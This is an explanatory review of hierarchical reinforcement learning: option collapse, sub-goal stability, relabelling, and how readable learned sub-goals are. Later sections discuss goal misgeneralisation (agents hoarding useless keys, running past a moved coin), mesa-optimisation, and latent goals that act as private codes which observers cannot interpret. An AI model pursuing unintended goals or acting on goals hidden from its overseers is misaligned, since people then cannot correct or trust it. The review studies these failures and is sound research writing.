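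In *Amidar*, where the player moves along a grid of paths, Harb and colleagues found that the agent switched options constantly without the cost. Adding the cost led it to keep each option for long stretches and end it at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

The scores are less clear evidence. In each of four games, the best agent with a deliberation cost beat the agent without one, by 880 to 512 in *Amidar* and 20,100 to 2,625 in *Hero*. But the researchers tried nine versions of the cost and only one agent without it, so comparing the best of the nine favored the agents with a cost. The results were also erratic. One agent with a small cost scored 0 in *Hero*, and in *Asterix* the scores under one form of the cost ranged from 700 to 8,700 with no steady trend. A designer has to match the cost to the size of the game's rewards.

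A deliberation cost favors options that last longer, regardless of what they do. An option that wanders around a room for 50 steps is penalized no more than one that walks 50 steps to a doorway, so the task reward still has to determine where the options go.

### One option that does everything

If the deliberation cost η is greater than any difference between the options' values, $A + \eta$ is always positive, and the agent learns never to switch options. One option then has to perform the whole task.

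This can also happen without a deliberation cost. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes it to the termination gradient, which suppresses an option that currently looks worse before the agent has explored it properly. Suppose one of two untrained options happens to reach the charger first. The agent then values that option more and chooses it more often, so the other gets little practice and remains poor. The paper's remedy includes an extra reward for options that behave differently from one another. The paper also lists a third failure, in which several options become nearly identical.

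All three are forms of option collapse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that the option-critic turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning when options last only one step or when a single option never ends. The policy over options makes every decision if options last one step, and the endless option makes them all if there is one. A similar collapse can occur when researchers train a sequence model and its controller together.

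Options can collapse without reducing the return, because primitive actions can represent an optimal policy in any MDP. Suppose three robots all take the shortest route to the charger. One uses a separate option for each hallway, another chooses a new option at every step, and the third follows one option all the way. All three earn the same return, so the gradient of the return does not favor the robot with distinct sub-goals. For this reason, *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) predicts that options trained only on return will disappear in the long run.

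Distinct options could still help the robot while it is learning, as the hallway options did in the 1999 experiments. But the option-critic's gradients measure how a small change to the agent would affect its return, not how much faster it would learn afterwards. So if training favours useful sub-goals at all, it may do so only temporarily.

### What the extra options contribute

Bacon and colleagues' method also learns faster in the four rooms when it has more options, but this benefit does not seem to depend on options lasting several steps. Liu and Jing (2026) tested this in *When Do Options Help?* by making the agent end its option after every step, and the benefit was nearly the same. In a version of the task where every move gave a reward of −1, going from one option to eight reduced the expected time to the goal from 963 steps to 117 with learned terminations and to 122 with forced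 ones.

The benefit came from a fault in how the options learned. The original settings make an option's policy very sensitive to small differences in value. If an action looks better than average by 0.008 the first time the agent tries it, its probability jumps from 25% to about 71%, and a difference of 0.032 raises it above 99.9%. The option then almost never tries anything else in that state, even if the action was poor. In one set of tests, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states.

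Adding options reduced the probability that all of them would be stuck in the same state from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, but it did not make any single option better. The extra options served as backups, which the agent often failed to use. With eight options, it preferred a stuck option in 43% of all states, even though at least one other would have worked.

Liu and Jing then fixed the problem by having agents take random actions 10% of the time during training. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal when agents take no random actions inside options during the test. Every agent ended its options after each step.

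| Number of options | Trained without random actions | Trained with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 963 | 37 |
| 2 | 822 | 45 |
| 4 | 384 | 55 |
| 8 | 122 | 85 |

One option was now enough, and adding more made the agent perform worse because it had to divide the same experience among them. Exploration also greatly improved one-option agents that used neural networks in two continuous versions of the task.

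With the original reward, learned terminations shortened the time to the goal by 12–24% when the agent had two options, made little difference with four, and lengthened it by 11–37% with eight. Liu and Jing explain the slowdown with a theorem. Exploration may favor an unfamiliar option, but a termination rule based only on current values can keep the agent on the familiar one. In the worst case, the agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate. If the agent uses the same values to choose options and to end them, the gradient leads towards a rule that ends every option at every step, so the rule adds nothing.

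These experiments cover only small navigation tasks, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to methods with a deliberation cost, because that cost changes the objective. Still, the experiments show that better performance with more options is poor evidence that the agent has found sub-goals.

### Learning sub-goals from many tasks

The argument that return gives no reason to prefer distinct options assumes a single task. An agent that faces many tasks could benefit from reusable options. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) introduced MODAC, a system for finding such options.

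In MODAC, a manager chooses among options and primitive actions to earn the task reward. Each option has its own reward function and termination condition, which together define its sub-goal. Both are neural networks, and nobody specifies which sub-goals they should define. The manager receives a description of the current task, but the options do not, so an option can't learn to solve whichever task the agent has been given.

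Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The agent practises a task. Each option's policy learns from that option's own reward, while the manager learns from the task reward.
2. The updated agent gathers new experience, often on a different task. The method works backwards through the earlier updates to calculate how a change in each option's reward function or termination condition would have altered the agent's performance. It then adjusts both to increase the task reward.

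MODAC creates sub-goals by calculating how much they help the agent with its tasks. Zheng and colleagues used a similar calculation to learn intrinsic rewards for agents without options.

Veeriah and colleagues first trained the system in four rooms, with goals in three of them. Three of the four learned options each led to one of those rooms. The fourth was redundant and led to one of two rooms, depending on where the agent started. With eight options, five led to rooms with goals, two mostly moved the agent left, and one had no clear sub-goal. The sub-goals therefore depended on both the tasks and the number of options the designer allowed.

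They then froze the options and gave them to a new, untrained manager with goals it had not seen. This agent learned much faster than one with only primitive actions. It chose an option 56% of the time, and because options lasted about five steps on average, they controlled more than 85% of its steps. In DeepMind Lab's first-person 3D mazes, options learned in small mazes helped new managers learn faster in large ones. The agent often used options to explore and primitive actions for the last stretch to the goal. In one set of mazes, it still did better than the agent without options, even counting the experience used to learn them.

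These results support the idea that many tasks can produce lasting sub-goals, but MODAC also penalized the manager for switching options during training. In the four rooms, the options transferred best with a penalty of 0.05. The experiment therefore combines reuse with the limited-computation argument of Harb and colleagues.

Having many tasks and a switching cost was not enough either. MODAC outperformed an option-critic that had both. The option-critic's options all learned from the task reward, whereas each MODAC option learned from its own reward. Veeriah and colleagues thus got better results with learned sub-goal rewards than without them.

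### Does hierarchy help beyond exploration?

When options help an agent learn, they may do so only by giving it better experience to learn from. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) separated this benefit from others in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They used four tasks in which a simulated ant had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents could learn these tasks, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress.

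In the researchers' main hierarchical system, the upper level set a new goal every ten steps. They varied this interval separately for collecting experience and for learning from it. For learning, all intervals longer than one step worked about equally well. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help in three of the four tasks, but an agent that changed its goal at every step still made some progress.

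Next, they trained a "shadow" agent that had no hierarchy and got 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent. If choosing among goals made learning easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than the hierarchical one. When it learned from the rewards of several steps at once, it did about as well in three tasks and slightly worse in the maze.

Two methods were then designed to collect equally good experience without any hierarchy. One trained two policies, one to earn task reward and the other to reach randomly drawn goals, and switched between them at random. The other trained five policies on the task reward and picked one at random for each stretch of steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agents in three of the four tasks, but the two fell short in different tasks. Both usually worked better when the agent kept to one policy for several steps before switching.

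Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. Committing to a behaviour for several steps and practising goals both helped, but the agent didn't need a higher level that learned which goals to set. They limited this conclusion to the designs and tasks they tested, which all used fixed intervals, and did not test whether skills transferred to new tasks.

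*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* reached a similar conclusion in a much larger experiment. The upper level of a NetHack agent repeatedly chose how much weight to give each of five rewards, such as those for exploring the map and eating, and the lower level acted to earn the weighted sum. During 40 billion steps of training, this agent started more slowly than the agents without a hierarchy but overtook them after about 5 billion. Changing how strongly the upper level discounted later rewards had little effect, which suggests that the advantage did not come from planning further ahead. Performance generally improved as the researchers added more rewards, which they took as a sign of better exploration. They wrote all five rewards, so the agent learned when to pursue each aim but did not discover the aims.

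The strongest evidence that options have benefits beyond better exploration comes from settings that involve no exploration. Klissarov and colleagues argue that an agent with option models can plan over long periods with fewer predictions, so fewer errors build up. The hallway options in the 1999 planning experiments helped in this way, since the planner never had to explore. MODAC's results in new mazes also support transfer as a benefit, although its options may have helped there mainly by improving exploration.

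Offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and gathers no experience of its own, provides a more direct test. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) observes that hierarchical methods outperform others in offline tasks that require reaching distant goals. One leading hierarchical method, HIQL, learns its values one step at a time, so learning from several steps at once can't explain its success either. An initial attempt to get the same benefits with a single-level policy still performed worse than the hierarchical methods.

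*Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026) proposes two explanations for why a hierarchy helps. It shortens the sequence of decisions each level has to consider, and it lets each level ignore different details. When a simulated ant moves through a maze, for example, the upper level needs the ant's location but not the position of its legs. The lower level needs the position of the legs but can ignore the location on open floor, because walking two metres takes the same movements anywhere there.

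Ignoring details lets an agent learn more from the same data. Suppose 4,000 recorded steps are spread evenly over 100 places and 20 leg positions. An agent that treats every combination separately has two examples of each. If the upper level ignores leg position, it has 40 examples of each place, and if the lower level ignores place, it has 200 examples of each leg position.

Wibault and colleagues designed a method to obtain both benefits. It represents each option as a vector trained to help the upper level predict the value of choosing that option and the lower level predict the value of each action. In offline walking and object-handling tasks, the method outperformed the alternatives they tested and had some success in tasks where all the others failed. This is good evidence that a hierarchy can help an agent use its data as well as gather it.

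In Wibault and colleagues' system, however, the agent chooses a new option at every step after training, so the benefit doesn't require it to commit to one option for long. During training, each option lasts a fixed number of steps. They chose fixed lengths partly because such options can't collapse, so the designer again decides how long an option lasts.

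## Whether a learned sub-goal stays stable

If a designer fixes the length of every option, the agent keeps to each sub-goal for that long. Most agents have more freedom, and their sub-goals may not last because the agent gives them up halfway, further training alters them, or new conditions make them useless. Whether we should want a sub-goal to last depends on which of these happens.

### Finishing a sub-goal once begun

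Suppose the robot is following the option for the bottom hallway when a slip leaves it closer to the right-hand hallway. It might now do better to choose again, but an agent that runs every option to its end can't switch. An agent that can interrupt options compares the value of continuing, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again, $V(s)$, at each step and switches whenever $V(s)$ is higher.

Sutton and colleagues proved that this rule never lowers the value of any state, and that it raises the value of every state from which the agent might go on to interrupt an option. This isn't obvious, because both values used in the rule assume an agent that always finishes its options.

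The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only its current option and must finish all later ones. If the condition for interrupting is never met, this agent behaves like one that never interrupts. If the condition is met in state $s$, interrupting raises the agent's expected return from $Q(s,o)$ to $V(s)$. The value $V(s)$ is accurate because the agent finishes every option it starts after that. The agent therefore does at least as well from every state as one that never interrupts. The same reasoning applies if it may also interrupt the next option, starting from the state where that option begins. Repeating this step gives, in the limit, an agent that interrupts whenever the condition is met, and no repetition can lower its value.

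Sutton and colleagues tested the rule on a navigation task in open space, where the agent moves 0.01 units at a time in any direction and each step gives a reward of −1. There are seven landmarks, one of them at the goal. Each has an option that heads straight for it from anywhere within a certain distance. An agent that finishes every option needs 600 steps at best. With interruption, it uses the same options and values but needs only 474 steps, because it cuts corners by turning towards the next landmark before reaching the current one. The best route using primitive actions takes 425 steps.

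In a second task, the agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1. Another can start anywhere beyond 0.5 and brings it to rest at 2. Without interruption, the agent has to brake almost to a standstill at 1 and accelerate again, which takes over 200 steps. With interruption, it switches to the second option before stopping at 1 and takes 121 steps. The sub-goal at position 1 is still useful because pursuing it moves the mass in the right direction until the second option becomes available.

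The theorem assumes that the options are fixed and the values accurate. Klissarov and colleagues point out that if the agent is still learning its options, unrestricted interruption can lead to option collapse, in which every option lasts one step. Inaccurate values can make an agent switch back and forth between options. Suppose the robot stands midway between two hallways, each five steps away and worth 1 when reached. After one step to the left, the left-hand hallway is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 and the right-hand one 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. If errors in the robot's estimates favour the right-hand hallway by more than 0.125, it turns round, and it may turn round again a step later. A deliberation cost makes such reversals less likely.

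### Two losses from commitment

Interruption changes how an agent uses its policy over options, but it doesn't change the policy. In their October 2026 paper on semi-Markov suboptimality, Liu and Jing separate the loss from finishing sub-goals during execution, after training, from the loss caused by having trained to finish them.

They illustrate both with a corridor around a rectangular block. The robot starts near the bottom right-hand corner, has to reach the top left-hand corner, and receives a reward of −1 per move. Its higher level can only choose sub-goals exactly five moves away. Going left takes 12 moves and going right takes 14, but each route has a shortcut that works half the time. When the robot enters the bottom left-hand corner, it may jump two cells up the left side. When it enters the bottom right-hand corner, it may jump to the top right-hand corner, only five moves from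 the goal.

| Average return | Finishes each sub-goal | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for finishing sub-goals | −12 | −11 |
| Best policy for choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

A robot that must finish each sub-goal before choosing another gains nothing from either shortcut. On the left, the jump takes it one cell past its sub-goal, so it has to step back. Its best route is therefore the shorter one on the left, with a return of −12. If the robot can choose again at every step, it continues upwards after the jump. This saves two moves half the time and raises the average return to −11, so the loss from execution is 1.

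The robot still goes left because its higher level learned which route is best for a robot that finishes its sub-goals. With a higher level trained to choose again at every step, the robot goes right. It reaches the corner in one move, and if it doesn't jump, it steps away and back to try again. These attempts take two moves on average, and the last stretch takes five, for a return of −8. The further difference of 3 is the return lost through training. If the robot follows this second policy but has to finish its sub-goals, it does worst of all, because after a lucky jump to the top right-hand corner it walks four cells back down to a sub-goal it no longer needs.

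Liu and Jing also proved when it is safe to choose again at every step. The higher level's policy must be the best one for the way it was trained to run its sub-tasks, and all the policies below it must stay fixed. In addition, the hierarchy must either have just two levels or let the higher level call directly anything that the levels below it can call. Without this last condition, reconsidering at the top can make things worse, because the levels in between choose according to rewards of their own, and they give a counterexample with more than two levels. (The proof also assumes bounded rewards and some minimum chance at every step that the task ends.)

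In a simulated ant task with random disturbances, letting a trained agent choose a new sub-goal at every step raised its success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. In three other robot tasks, the gain was only two or three percentage points. In a slippery version of the four-rooms task, an option-critic agent with eight options took 28.9 steps to reach the goal when it completed each option and 23.4 when it could leave options early. A version trained for leaving options early took 16.8 steps.

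But in the same experiments, agents that chose their sub-goal again at every step from the start of training learned less well. This fits the earlier finding that commitment helps mainly by improving exploration. So an agent should often finish its sub-goals while it is gathering experience, but it has little reason to do so once it has good value estimates.

### Keeping a sub-goal while training continues

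In the navigation examples, the options did the same thing every time. When both levels of a hierarchy are learning, the same higher-level choice can lead to different behavior as training continues. Suppose the higher level sets the simulated ant a goal of reaching (3, 4). Early in training, the lower level can barely make the ant walk, and it gets only as far as (1, 0). The higher level stores the goal, the result and the task reward. After another million steps of training, the ant can reach (3, 4) reliably, but the stored record still links that goal to a failure. If the higher level learns from the record, it will avoid setting that goal.

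This problem is called non-stationarity, because the higher level's decision process keeps changing while it learns. It could discard old experience, but that would waste a lot of data. The goal-setting system that Nachum and colleagues built for the ant, HIRO, keeps the experience and changes the order in the record. It looks for the goal that makes the recorded movements most probable under the lower level's current policy:

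$$\tilde g_t = \arg\max_{g}\; \prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \pi_{\text{low}}(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)$$

Here $c$ is the number of steps between one order and the next, $a_i$ is the action the ant took in state $s_i$, and $g_i$ is the candidate goal $g$ adjusted for how far the ant has moved since the order. Suppose the record contains three actions. Given the goal (3, 4), the current lower level would take them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, whose product is 0.002. Given (1, 0), the probabilities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, whose product is 0.21. HIRO therefore replaces (3, 4) with (1, 0) and leaves the result and the reward unchanged. *SHIRO* (2022), a paper on a later variant, explains that the record now contains an order that would make the current lower level behave in roughly the recorded way.

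Nachum and colleagues found that the correction helped significantly. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) independently supports this finding. In a U-shaped ant maze, agents that relabelled their experience learned faster than agents that didn't, and HIRO's method did better than hindsight relabelling. These results come from only one maze, averaged over about five runs.

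The correction repairs the higher level's memory, but the lower level continues to change. A designer can stop this by freezing the lower level. Nachum and colleagues also tried this, training the lower level on random goals for two million steps and then freezing it while the higher level learned. They argue for letting the lower level keep learning because it can then practise in parts of the environment that the ant reaches only later.

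Liu and Jing saw a similar drawback when they froze a set of options and retrained the level above. The retrained level called different options in different places, so the frozen options had to work in situations they had rarely practised. With four options and a moderately slippery floor, the agent with frozen options took 34.0 steps to reach the goal, while an agent whose levels all kept learning took 16.5. But with eight options and the most slippery floor, the agent with frozen options was slightly ahead, at 30.0 steps to 34.1.

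An agent can also lose a useful sub-goal by abandoning it too early. Some methods learn an option's initiation set by recording where the option succeeds. Klissarov and colleagues describe how this can reinforce early failures. If an unpractised option fails from some state, the agent becomes less likely to start it there, so the option gets less practice in that state and keeps failing. The initiation set shrinks, even though more training might have made the option work. One remedy is a bonus for trying the option in states where its policy is most likely to improve.

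During training, we usually want a sub-goal's meaning to stay constant while the agent gets better at reaching it. HIRO's goals keep the same meaning because its designers defined them as positions, so (3, 4) refers to the same place throughout training. A latent goal is a learned vector with no meaning fixed in advance, so the same vector might send the ant left at one stage of training and right at another.

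### Goals that outlast their training

Whole agents can have the opposite problem, in which a goal persists after its training has ended. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Most of the agents then trained on a different object in a second stage. Each stage lasted three million steps. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in the same maze and recording which one it reached first. They used 100 mazes per pair.

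The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The scores also showed that features of the first goal stayed attractive after the second stage, even when the second goal differed in both colour and shape. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on black crosses and then on red crosses should therefore value crosses a lot and red rather little. Reversing the two stages could change the result considerably.

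This is good evidence that an agent's goals depend on its whole training history. But the agents in this analysis trained in mazes that contained only the current goal, so the old object was absent during the second stage and they could not lose reward by going to it. The results show that goals can persist when training does not discourage them, but not that they resist correction. The agents also had no options, so the preference that lasted was a property of the whole policy.

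### Keeping a sub-goal when conditions change

A lasting sub-goal can be useful when conditions change. A robot that has learned to reach doorways should still be able to do so after its charger moves to another room, and MODAC's options were useful in new mazes for this reason. A lasting sub-goal becomes a problem when the agent keeps seeking an outcome that no longer helps with the task.

The keys-and-chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues, first published in 2021 and based on a suggestion by Matthew Barnett, was among the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. The agent collected keys it could not use, and it was sometimes distracted by the icons in the corner of the screen that show which keys it already holds. It then spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those icons, with chests still unopened. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect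 as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

They treat the keys as an instrumental goal, useful only as a means, and distinguish this from cases where the agent confuses the goal with a place or a direction. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour.

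An agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young, by contrast, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both experiments used mazes and image-based networks, so there seems to be no simple rule for which feature an agent will follow.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeated the keys-and-chests test in 2025 with a rebuilt environment. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the rest, like the test mazes, had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents still overvalued keys until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests. So adding a few such examples isn't always enough, although 2% had helped a lot in CoinRun.

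To see why rare examples may fail, suppose that hoarding keys halves the agent's return in mazes with surplus keys, which make up 1% of training. If returns are otherwise similar, hoarding lowers the average return by only 0.5%, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss. The paper's alternative is to train on regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in a given maze. An adversary selects mazes with high regret, so it should pick the ones with surplus keys, where the shortfall is 50%. The researchers proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its return is within the same margin of the best possible under any mixture of those mazes.

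Regret-based training was mostly more robust than ordinary training, but one version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. It estimated the best possible return in a maze from the best return the agent had achieved there. In mazes with few chests, the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low and gave the adversary a poor measure of which mazes mattered. When the researchers supplied the true best return, their strongest method generalised well even if only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys at the outset. Calculating the true best return required solving each maze exactly, which wouldn't be possible in most realistic tasks.

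### From sub-goals to unintended goals

The surplus keys suggest that when training reinforces a means to the task reward, the agent comes to pursue the means directly. If it keeps doing so when the means no longer serves the task, it has a goal that nobody intended.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, is a well-known source for this kind of concern. It discusses mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that runs its own optimisation process. The model's inner objective may then differ from the one its designers trained it on. Langosco and colleagues cite the paper for the further point that, if complex tasks are full of proxies for the training objective, it may be very hard to predict which objective a trained system will have.

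In a hierarchical agent, a sub-goal reward directly reinforces means. For an agent without options, the task reward reinforces collecting keys only in so far as they open chests. But the original training mazes always had a chest that needed a key, so "collect every key" earned the same reward as "collect a key if a chest needs one", and nothing in training favoured the more careful rule. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the real objective or that come up more often. Collecting keys meets the second condition, since the agent has to pick up a key before it can open any chest.

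The claim that the agent pursues the means *directly* is more open to challenge, because the agent might have a habit of moving towards key-shaped objects without representing keys as a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it.

Their closer study of CoinRun shows how hard it is to identify what an agent is pursuing. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated values. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor had learned to move right, even though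 the critic had learned to value the wall.

The argument doesn't require internal optimisation, though. An agent that competently collects useless keys in mazes it has never seen will waste time whether or not it represents keys as a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to people, who usually care more about food or love than about maximising their number of descendants, even though evolution selected for reproduction. A hierarchical agent is designed to pursue sub-goals directly, but only at the lower level, where a component's objective is a means to the whole agent's goal. A component that seeks keys makes the whole agent seek keys only if a higher level selects that component.

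The best reply to the argument is that an option's value should fall when it stops being useful, and the higher level can then stop selecting it or interrupt it before it finishes. Hierarchy might offer some protection, because a single network without options has no separate value for "fetch a key" to compare with the alternatives.

The reply holds only if the value falls. The CoinRun critic kept assigning high value to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere, so a higher level of the hierarchy that relied on such a critic would have received no signal to switch. Langosco and colleagues also tested their agents without letting them learn in the new conditions, so their results show that a pursuit can persist in a frozen agent, but not how long it would persist in one that was still learning.

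### A frozen higher level and one that is still learning

Suppose an agent has one option for fetching a key and another for opening a chest, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It trained in mazes with many chests, where its higher level learned a value of 1.5 for fetching and 1.3 for opening when the agent holds one key and can see another. The agent then moves to mazes with a single chest and many keys. Opening the chest takes two steps and gives a reward of 1 on the second, so its true value is 0.9. Fetching another key first takes four steps and returns the agent to a state that the higher level represents the same way, so its true value is at most 0.9⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

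If the higher level is frozen, it keeps its old values and fetches every key before it opens the chest. Fetching five surplus keys takes 20 extra steps and reduces its return from 0.9 to about 0.11. Interruption doesn't help, because the interruption rule compares the same two outdated values.

If the higher level is still learning, it updates its estimate each time an option ends, as in SMDP Q-learning. Suppose α is 0.5. The first fetch earns nothing and leads back to a situation the agent values at 1.5. The new target is 0.9⁴ × 1.5 ≈ 0.98, and the estimate for fetching drops halfway towards it, to 1.24. Opening now has the higher estimate, 1.3, so the agent opens the chest. It receives less than it expected, and the estimate for opening falls to 1.1. The same happens in the next two mazes.

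| | Estimate for fetching | Estimate for opening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| After the first maze | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| After the second maze | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| After the third maze | 0.85 | 0.95 |

From the fourth maze onwards, the agent goes straight to the chest. It has made three useless trips in all, whereas the frozen agent makes five in every maze. The agent can correct itself this way only if the new mazes still provide the task reward, which it may not receive after deployment.

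A higher level that plans could avoid even those three trips without further learning. If its option models are accurate and its state includes the number of chests left, it can calculate before acting that opening is worth 0.9 and fetching at most 0.59. A frozen agent can therefore also drop a useless sub-goal, provided it recalculates the sub-goal's value instead of relying on what was true in training.

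The option for fetching keys is the same in all three agents, and it will still bring back a key whenever the higher level selects it. This stability is useful because, if chests become plentiful again, the agent that is still learning has to relearn when a second key is worth fetching, but not how to fetch one.

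## Whether an agent's sub-goals can be read

If we could see that an agent was about to fetch a useless key, we could stop it. A hierarchy seems to make this easier because the agent makes fewer, larger choices. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that it could give people an "interpretable interface" to an AI system. The forces at a robot's joints mean little to a person, but someone could follow steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and correct the robot if one was wrong. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. The steps in their example already have English names, whereas an agent that discovers its own options may identify them only by numbers or vectors.

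### Three tests

We can use three tests of increasing strength to judge whether an agent's sub-goals can be read. In the identity test, an observer must tell which option is running. In the outcome test, the observer must name the outcome the option is directed toward. In the intervention test, the observer must change the agent's representation of that outcome and show that the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

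Suppose the robot in the four rooms stores the number of its current option in memory. If we find a 3 there, we know which option is running, even if we don't know what option 3 does. If we also know that option 3 aims for the right-hand hallway, we can pass the outcome test. For the intervention test, we could replace the 3 with the number of the bottom-hallway option and see whether the robot turns towards the bottom hallway.

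The intervention test matters because a representation can match the sub-goal without affecting what the agent does. For example, the robot might also keep a log of its choices. The log would always contain the right number, but changing it wouldn't change the robot's route. A classifier trained on a neural network's activity could pick up something like this log. It could also pick up a record of where the robot started, if trips to one hallway usually start in the same place.

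An intervention also needs a control, because almost any large change to a network's activity will alter the agent's behaviour. Researchers should compare the intended change with a random one of similar size, and check that the agent pursues the predicted outcome rather than just behaving differently.

### Options that people have named

Sub-goals are easiest to read when a person has written them. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021), a human expert supplies true-or-false statements about the environment, such as "the agent has reached a certain object". Each sub-goal is one of these statements and has its own option, which receives a fixed reward for making the statement true and ends only when it is true. An observer can read the current sub-goal from the program and start a different option by selecting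 another statement.

The system also learns logical rules about what each sub-goal requires and what follows from achieving it. One rule might be that the agent needs a key to open a door. These rules can help an observer understand why the agent pursues one sub-goal before another.

However, an option's name describes what the designer trained it to do, which may differ from what it learned. If the key was always in the corner during training, an option called "fetch the key" may have learned to go to the corner, an example of goal misgeneralisation. Xu and Fekri track how often each sub-task succeeds and penalise the higher level for choosing one with a success rate below 90%. This would expose an option that seldom reaches the key, but not one that reaches it only because the key is in the corner. To detect the latter, someone has to move the key and test the option again. The same check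 is necessary when a language model supplies the names instead of a person.

### How a latent goal can become a private code

A latent goal is a learned vector without a readable name, but the higher level of a hierarchy can still use it to direct the lower one. Suppose the higher level can send code A or code B, and the lower level has learned to steer a robot to the left-hand hallway for A and the right-hand one for B. Swapping the codes at both levels would leave the robot's behavior and task reward unchanged. Training on that reward therefore doesn't favor either assignment, and two training runs could settle on opposite codes. The same code could also mean different things in different rooms, as long as both levels used it consistently.

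Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this problem. In their system, a "Manager" sends a goal vector to a "Worker", which chooses the actions. They could have trained the Manager to send whatever vectors improved the Worker's actions, but they argued that this would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning". They instead defined a goal as a direction. The Manager represents each situation as a point in a learned latent space, and the goal is the direction in which that point should move over the next several steps. The Worker receives an extra reward for following these directions:

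$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current point, $g_{t-i}$ is the goal from $i$ steps ago, and $c$ is the number of past steps the reward covers, set to 10 in the paper. The cosine is 1 if the point has moved in the direction of the goal, 0 if it has moved at right angles to it, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. If the goal is (1, 0) and the point has moved by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6.

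The goal now has a definite meaning within the latent space, but an observer still doesn't know what its directions correspond to in the game. If we rotate both vectors by 90 degrees, the goal becomes (0, 1), the movement becomes (−4, 3), and the cosine is still 0.6. The reward therefore doesn't determine which direction stands for "up the ladder".

The researchers used recordings of play to work out what some goals meant. For each goal in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, they found the later state that lay closest to the goal's direction. The few states that came up often were useful places on the way to the key. Two of them roughly matched the ladder and the key, which Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen by hand as sub-goals.

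This is some evidence that an observer can pass the outcome test, but the search only considers states the agent went on to visit. It will always find a closest match, even for a goal the agent failed to reach. An observer also can't use the search to find out what the agent is currently pursuing.

In *Seaquest*, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the Manager's goals during play, then gave the Worker one of them as a constant input for a whole episode. With different goals, the submarine kept to different parts of the screen or made different manoeuvres, and one goal made it swim up for air. The goals therefore influence the Worker. But the researchers interpreted each goal after seeing its effect, so the test did not show that they could predict that effect.

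The Worker in FeUdal Networks also learns from the task reward, so its goals may not account for everything it does. Removing the task reward from the Worker's training made the agent perform worse.

### Goals decoded into images

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) built Director, a system that can turn its latent goals into pictures. Director learns a world model, which compresses what the agent observes into a state vector of 1,024 numbers, predicts how that vector will change, and can reconstruct an image from it. Every eight steps, a manager picks a goal by making eight choices with eight possibilities each, giving about 16.8 million combinations. A decoder converts these choices into the same kind of vector, so the world model can also reconstruct an image of the goal. The worker earns reward for making its state resemble the goal.

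In one maze, the images showed a simulated ant's goals in order, first a purple wall in the middle, then the object that gave the reward, then the wall behind it. In Crafter, a survival game, they showed more wood and stone in the agent's inventory and, at nightfall, a small cave or island where it could hide from monsters. An observer can see these images while the worker is still on its way to the goal, which the search through recordings in FeUdal Networks didn't allow.

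A decoded image can leave out part of the goal. In a walking task, the image showed a figure leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the goal probably also specified a high forward speed, which a still image can't show.

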